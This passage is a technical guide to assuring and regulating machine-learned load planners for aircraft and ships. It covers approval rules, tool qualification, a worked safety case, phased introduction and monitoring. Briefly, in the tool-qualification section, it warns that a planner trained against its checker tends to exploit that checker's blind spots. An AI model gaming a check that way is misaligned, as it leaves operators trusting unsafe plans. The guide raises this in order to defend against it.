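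If the detector misses an unusual load, that does not by itself put an unsafe plan on an aircraft, because the checker still tests the plan. The planner may also handle an unusual load well, or fail on an ordinary one. The detector's main use is to keep the statistical bound valid. If it refuses every load outside the tested range, the bound applies to the loads that the planner still handles. If it misses some, the operator has to add their share of the traffic to the bound, unless separate tests have covered them.

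## Getting approval and keeping it

A learned planner usually doesn't need its own certificate, because most planning software runs on the ground as a tool of an airline or shipping line, and the authorities supervise that operator. The operator therefore has to gather evidence that the planner is safe and keep that evidence up to date, often before any official asks for it.

### Who approves what

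A classification society approves a loading computer for one particular ship, and that approval does not cover the program ashore that proposed the loading plan. Changing the approved algorithms can end the approval, so a supplier should keep a learned planner in a separate program, where it can be retrained without changing the loading computer.

The current EU aviation rule on computerised mass-and-balance systems requires the airline to verify that the system's output is within the limits in the aircraft's flight manual. The rule appears with *AMC2 CAT.POL.MAB.100(b) Mass and balance, loading* (2014) from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, and EASA's accompanying guidance sets the interval between verifications at six months or less. The same wording applies in Britain, in UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.POL.MAB.105(b) Mass and balance data and documentation*.

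An airline with 200 departures a day makes about 36,000 plans in six months. The TUI flight with the wrong passenger weights left 11 days after staff first noticed the fault, so a six-monthly test could easily have missed it. The guidance also calls for a system to check that changes to input data go in properly and that the software works correctly "on a continuous basis". For a planner that its supplier updates often, this continuous checking matters more than the interval between tests.

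The rule becomes stricter on 27 March 2028, when airlines will have to verify the output against their own operations manual wherever its limits are tighter than the flight manual's. For example, the airline that flies the small aircraft might include the 20.36 m limit, which allows for weight errors, in its manual. A plan with its centre of gravity at 20.375 m would then pass today's legal test against the manufacturer's 20.4 m limit but fail the new one.

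The same amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/24* (2025), keeps the airline responsible for load planning and mass-and-balance calculations even if another company does them. Buying a planner from a supplier does not change that. For each load, the person supervising the loading must also sign to confirm that it matches the documents, and the commander must sign to accept it. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-CAT* (2025) recommends that, where possible, whoever supervises the loading should not also be responsible for planning it. An airline would lose that separation if it made one employee responsible for both the planning software and the loading team.

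When a supplier says its learned planner is "approved", the approval may not cover how the planner arranges loads. DNV's Steel Load Planner passes its centres of gravity to the ship's loading computer, but approval of that computer does not extend to the method that arranged the coils. For aircraft, the EU rule on mass-and-balance systems concerns their output and does not require an authority to examine how the software chose the positions. An assessor should ask for the certificate and check who issued it, for which version, and whether it covers any trained part.

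### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is the evidence a regulator asks for before anyone may rely on a tool's output without further checking. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) described when it expects AI-based tools to be qualified. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If safety depends on an output that nobody has verified this way, EASA expects the tool to be qualified, with stricter evidence where the risk is greater.

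This choice determines whether the operator, to get approval, has to show that its checks are complete or that a trained network can be trusted. The paper is a conference contribution, not a rule, and its wording ("may not") leaves the decision to each branch of aviation.

Aviation has long required some software tools to be qualified. Under DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft, a tool must be qualified when it replaces or reduces required work and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C sorts these tools by three criteria, and its companion, DO-330, lists the evidence needed for each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. Neither standard governs load planning, but the criteria apply well to it.

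| Criterion | What the tool could do | Counterpart in load planning | Level, from the most to the least critical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an error into the product | A planner whose plans go straight to the loaders | TQL-1 to TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping other work | A checker that replaces the crew's own lashing calculation | TQL-4 or TQL-5 |
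| 3 | Miss an error, with no other work dropped | A checker used alongside existing checks | TQL-5 |

With an independent checker, the planner no longer falls in the first row, and the burden of proof moves to the checker. This is a good exchange because the checker is small and people wrote it from known formulas. The light levels in the last two rows would still be too lenient for it. Those levels are light because a checking tool does harm only if somebody else has already made an error, but a planner trained against its checker, or selected for a high pass rate, tends to make exactly the errors that the checker misses. If the checker is the last barrier before loading, the operator should hold it to a standard closer to the first row.

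For a load plan, "fully" should mean that the checker tests every plan against every limit, from the first lift to arrival. A six-monthly test of the software does not achieve this, nor does a person who looks over finished plans. The answer can also differ from one limit to the next, as in this invented airline:

| Limit | What tests it on every final plan | Does the airline rely on the planner? |
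|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity in flight | Plan checker | No |
| Floor strength | Plan checker | No |
| Separation of dangerous goods | Only the planner's own mask | Yes |
| Tipping during loading | Nothing, because the checker ignores the loading order | Yes |

The airline cannot claim the exemption for its planner as a whole. It could try to qualify the planner for the last two limits, but adding two tests to the checker would take far less work.

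Late changes can also undo a full verification. The EU rule lets an airline set a maximum last-minute change, below which staff need not prepare new documents. Suppose that maximum is 500 kg, and the checker has passed a plan for the small aircraft with a centre of gravity of 20.36 m. Adding 500 kg at the rearmost position gives

$$\frac{80{,}000 \times 20.36 + 500 \times 28}{80{,}500} = 20.41 \text{ m}$$

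which is behind the manufacturer's limit, although staff followed the procedure. Either the checker has to run again after every change, or the plan needs enough margin for the largest change allowed.

Neither verifying the output nor qualifying the planner would correct a wrong weight in the input, so the operator has to weigh and cross-check the cargo with either approach.

### Rules in preparation

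As of early December 2026, none of the documents in the table sets a binding safety requirement for a load planner on the ground.

| Document | State | Does it reach a load planner? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) | Published for comment on 10 November 2025 | Not yet, but later rules may |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | As guidance only |
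| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026 | No |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | In aviation, only through aviation rules |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | IMO's 2025 timetable: voluntary code in May 2026, mandatory code by July 2030 | Only as a function of an autonomous ship |
| DNV's recommended practice on AI-enabled systems | Published in 2023, voluntary | Yes, if a contract calls for it |
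| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and AI | Published in 2024 | No, it covers road vehicles |
| ISO 22440, functional safety and AI | Draft | Possibly, through its appendix on tools |

EASA has proposed a general framework, which it says will support AI first in the branches of aviation that the AI Act names, and later in others. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each branch. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists air operations and ground handling among the rules to amend, so that second proposal is the most likely route to a binding requirement for an airline's planner.

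The Concept Paper is closer in its technical content. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning, the method behind most academic ship planners, and covers systems that work with no person present. EASA's levels depend on the role people play. A planner that offers plans to a loadmaster fits Level 1 (assistance), while one that releases plans automatically under supervision is nearer Level 2. An operator that moves from the first to the second should expect more questions about human oversight, even if the network stays the same.

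ED-324, known as ARP6983 in the United States, is the industry standard that regulators may later accept as a way to comply. Its first issue would not help an unchecked load planner. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers aircraft and air traffic systems, and only networks trained offline on labelled examples. It also stops at assurance level C, which is for failures with "major" effects. A plan that makes an aircraft uncontrollable has catastrophic effects, which call for level A. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* sets a target of 30 June 2027 for a study of what reinforcement learning would need beyond ED-324. The standard's publication date has already slipped from June 2026.

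The AI Act's dates come from an amending law of July 2026, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The December 2027 date covers stand-alone systems on a list that includes employment, education and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry names road traffic and utilities, but not ships or aircraft. The August 2028 date covers safety components of regulated products. Aviation is treated separately. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The amendment adds this duty to seven articles of the EU's aviation law, including Article 31, the legal basis of the load-control rule that applies from 2028.

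Lawyers could still dispute whether a load planner is a safety component. Cooley reports that a function which only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A planner optimises, but its failure can be dangerous if its plans go straight to the loaders. With a full independent check, a supplier could argue that a bad plan leads only to a rejection, but that depends on the check reliably catching dangerous plans.

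The AI Act amends the EU directive on marine equipment, according to the Act's title as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That directive concerns equipment on board, so it does not cover a planner in a shipping line's office. The IMO code would matter for a planner that was part of an autonomous ship, such as one that decided on ballast with no officer aboard. Among the functional-safety standards, the draft ISO 22440 deserves the most attention because it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

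### Do existing tool rules suffice?

People who think existing rules are enough can point out that a regulator can judge a planner's plans without understanding the planner. A conventional solver can also return a dangerous plan if its model leaves out a limit, and nobody has demanded special rules for solvers. The line between learned planners and solvers is also blurred, because EASA counts search and optimisation methods as AI, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. A rule written for "AI" might therefore cover the solver that an airline keeps as its fallback.

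Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that established software safety methods do not apply to trained components, because these are developed in a completely different way. SAE International and EUROCAE explain that in ordinary software, people write the design, other people can read it, and each piece of code traces back to a requirement, whereas training produces a design that people cannot directly understand and that has no such trace.

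The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned a study of the same question, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021). It found that the existing safety principles are strong, but that the guidance on applying them needs interpretation for machine learning. British nuclear practice requires evidence that the makers of safety software worked to a high standard and that independent people have tested the finished product. Independent testing can provide strong evidence for a learned planner, but the evidence from how it was made is weak.

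Each side is right about one of EASA's two cases. When the operator verifies every plan fully, existing tool rules need only small additions, chiefly a ban on training against the final checker and a requirement to treat retraining as a new version. When the operator relies on unchecked output, the existing rules are inadequate. For example, the stricter DO-330 levels require developers to measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A single run of a neural network executes nearly all of its code, so a high score reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour. This case needs its own rules, and the first issue of ED-324 will not provide them for planners. Until such rules exist, operators have good reason to verify every plan fully.

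### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with one main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a trained component. Its six stages run alongside development and cover scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. If the team finds a problem at one stage, it may have to return to an earlier one.

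AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, which here come from the table of hazards and safeguards. Most of these requirements apply to the checker, the scales and the loaders. The planner only has to deliver a complete plan on time and avoid causing more rejections than the fallback can handle.

An airline that wants to use a learned planner for the small aircraft might make this top claim: "On the listed routes, with five pallets of 2,000 to 6,000 kg each and at most 22,000 kg in total, no more than 1 in 100,000 plans released to the loaders breaks a safety limit." The figures are invented.

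| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The list of limits is complete, and the planner receives only loads within the stated range | Review of the list against every manual; a program that refuses other loads | A limit is missing from the list |
| Requirements | The fallback can handle the rejections if they stay below 2% | Timed drills, including a morning when every plan fails | The 2% is an average, and one fault can cause hundreds of rejections at once |
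| Data | Training and test loads resemble real ones | Comparison with a year of flights, by route, season and type of cargo | The records hold the weights on the labels, not the true weights |
| Learning | The final checker played no part in training or in the choice of version | Dated records of every version, its reward and its tests | Developers saw the checker's verdicts and adjusted the reward |
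| Verification | The checker passes an unsafe plan at most once in 100,000 plans | 300,000 fresh loads, with a second program judging every accepted plan | Both programs contain the same misreading of a manual |
| Deployment | The planner, checker and staff perform in service as they did in the tests | Parallel running, position scans and comparison with measured weights | Staff come to trust the plans and stop looking at the aircraft |

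The doubts matter as much as the evidence, because an assessor can ask what the airline did about each one. The doubt about scope is the most serious, because if the list lacks a limit, the 300,000 clean results show only that the plans met an incomplete list. Testing the list on known bad loads, such as the five vehicles on the National Airlines flight, reduces this doubt more than further random tests would.

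A rate of one unsafe plan in 100,000 is also less impressive than it looks, because at 200 plans a day it would mean about three unsafe plans every four years. The airline may believe the true rate is far lower, but it would need more evidence to claim that.

The checker needs its own branch of the safety case, outside AMLAS. Because people wrote it, conventional evidence applies: formal proof of the arithmetic where possible, comparison with approved software, and review by someone who did not work on the planner.

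Paterson and colleagues concentrate on offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Their method therefore suits a planner that imitates a solver better than one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has no labelled answers, so at the data stage the developer has to examine the simulator, the reward and the program that generates cargo. If the simulator leaves out fuel burn, for example, the planner never learns about the in-flight limit, however realistic its cargo is. A developer who could use either kind of training will find more ready-made guidance for imitation in both AMLAS and the first issue of ED-324.

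### Entry into service

The safest way to start is to run the learned planner in parallel with human planners. The software plans every real load, but the loaders follow the human plan. The human planners should finish their own plan before they see the software's, so that copying doesn't distort the comparison.

The checker should test both the human plans and the planner's, because human plans can also be wrong and the airline needs their rejection rate as a baseline. Suppose the checker rejects 3% of the human plans and 2% of the planner's, but the typical margin at the rear limit is 20 cm for the human plans and 5 cm for the planner's. Despite its lower rejection rate, the planner has removed most of the margin that absorbed wrong weights and late changes.

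Parallel running is less informative for ships. At the first port, the learned planner might place a container where the human planner did not, but the ship is loaded to the human plan, so at the second port the learned planner starts from the human planner's stow. Even after a year of this, nobody has seen how the learned planner handles the results of its own earlier choices. A shipping line can get some of this evidence by simulating whole voyages with real cargo lists, and the rest by using the learned planner on short voyages first.

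An airline could widen the use of the planner in steps like these, with conditions that it writes down beforehand:

| Phase | Use | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Loaders follow the human plan | 3,000 plans without an accepted unsafe one, and an explanation for every rejection |
| Limited routes | Ordinary pallets between two airports with good scales, while human planners are on duty | Another 3,000 plans, rejections no higher than forecast, and a successful drill with the planner switched off |
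| Wider use | One new route, aircraft type or class of cargo at a time | The same conditions for each addition |
| Full use | Everything in the approved scope | None, but the airline goes back a phase after any accepted unsafe plan |

With 200 departures a day, the first phase could end after 15 days. That would be too soon for an airline whose cargo changes with the seasons, so the condition should also name a period that includes the busiest weeks. With 20 flights a day on the limited routes, the second phase takes five months. A run of 3,000 clean plans supports a bound of only 1 in 1,000, far short of the top claim, but the run is meant to show whether real loads, data and staff behave as the larger simulated test assumed.

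The limited phase will show how often the learned planner fails, so it should begin on routes where a rejection does little harm. A remote airport with one evening departure and nobody trained to plan loads would be a poor place to start.

### Monitoring

EASA suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect degraded performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. With a load planner, the operator can detect much of this from figures the checker already produces.

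With 200 plans a day and a normal rejection rate of 2%, an airline expects 28 rejections a week. If rejections are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 5, so a sensible alarm threshold is 44 or more rejections in a week. This would give a false alarm about once every six or seven years. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would have about a 96% chance of sounding within the first week.

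Too few rejections should also raise an alarm. A day without any is normal and will happen about six times a year. A week without any is practically impossible at a 2% rate, so most likely the checker has stopped working or someone has loosened a limit. The airline can test for this by sending the checker a known bad plan every morning, using a separate test account so that the plan can never reach the loaders. This test also helps to meet the EU guidance on continuous correct operation.

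Margins give an earlier warning than rejections because every flight has a margin. Suppose the distance to the rear limit averages 15 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The average over a day's 200 flights then has a standard deviation of only about 0.35 cm. If an update to the planner cuts the true average to 13 cm, the drop will be obvious within a day. The airline should also count the plans that finish within a centimetre or two of a limit, since their number can grow while the average stays steady.

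Rejections and margins come from calculated values, so neither reveals a wrong weight. To detect one, the airline has to track the difference between calculated and measured values, such as the load on the nose wheel. Random errors should average out over many flights. A persistent difference on one route suggests a faulty scale or a shipper who understates weights.

### What to repeat after a change

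An operator should freeze the planner before the final tests and not let it keep learning in service, because the tests would not cover a planner that changed after every flight. ED-324 also excludes learning in service. The operator can still collect data in service and use them to train the next version offline.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Statistical test on fresh loads, the permanent set of past failures, the checker's miss rate on the new plans, and a short parallel run |
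| Planner compressed or moved to another computer | The same loads through both installations; if any plan differs, treat it as a retrained planner |
| New route or kind of cargo | The scope and data claims, a separate test for the new loads, and limited use first |
| Corrected limit | Tests of the checker, and a recheck of past plans to find any that broke the correct limit |
| New source of weights or bookings | Comparison with scales and counts before anyone relies on it |
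| New ship, even a sister ship | Approval of its own loading computer, its hull data and limits, and a parallel run |
| Modified or reweighed aircraft | Its empty mass and centre of gravity in both planner and checker, then a test on standard loads |

The team that maintains the planner does not see every change. On the TUI flight, an upgrade to the reservation system caused the trouble. The operator therefore needs everyone who supplies data to agree to announce changes in advance.

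Retraining can also have legal consequences where the AI Act applies directly. Cooley notes that systems of a type on the market before the compliance date can continue without new duties as long as their design stays materially unchanged. After a significant change, the full duties apply to the changed system. Before promising customers regular updates, a supplier should settle with its lawyers which kinds of retraining would count as a significant change.

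Small changes to an aircraft can go unnoticed. The EU guidance lets an airline use one average empty mass and centre of gravity for a group of similar aircraft. Each aircraft's own centre of gravity may differ from that average by up to 0.5% of the wing's mean chord, its average front-to-back width. After any weighing or change of equipment, the airline should check that the aircraft is still within this tolerance.

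If the mean chord of the small aircraft is 4 m, the tolerance is 2 cm. Since the empty aircraft makes up 60,000 of the 80,000 kg at take-off, the loaded centre of gravity could be 1.5 cm from its calculated position. That is slightly more than the 1.3 cm standard deviation that weight errors cause in the aft plan. The error is also in the same direction on every flight of that aircraft, so it does not average out. If a planner is rewarded for loading close to the rear limit, the airline should give both planner and checker the individual aircraft's values, or add the full 1.5 cm to the margin.
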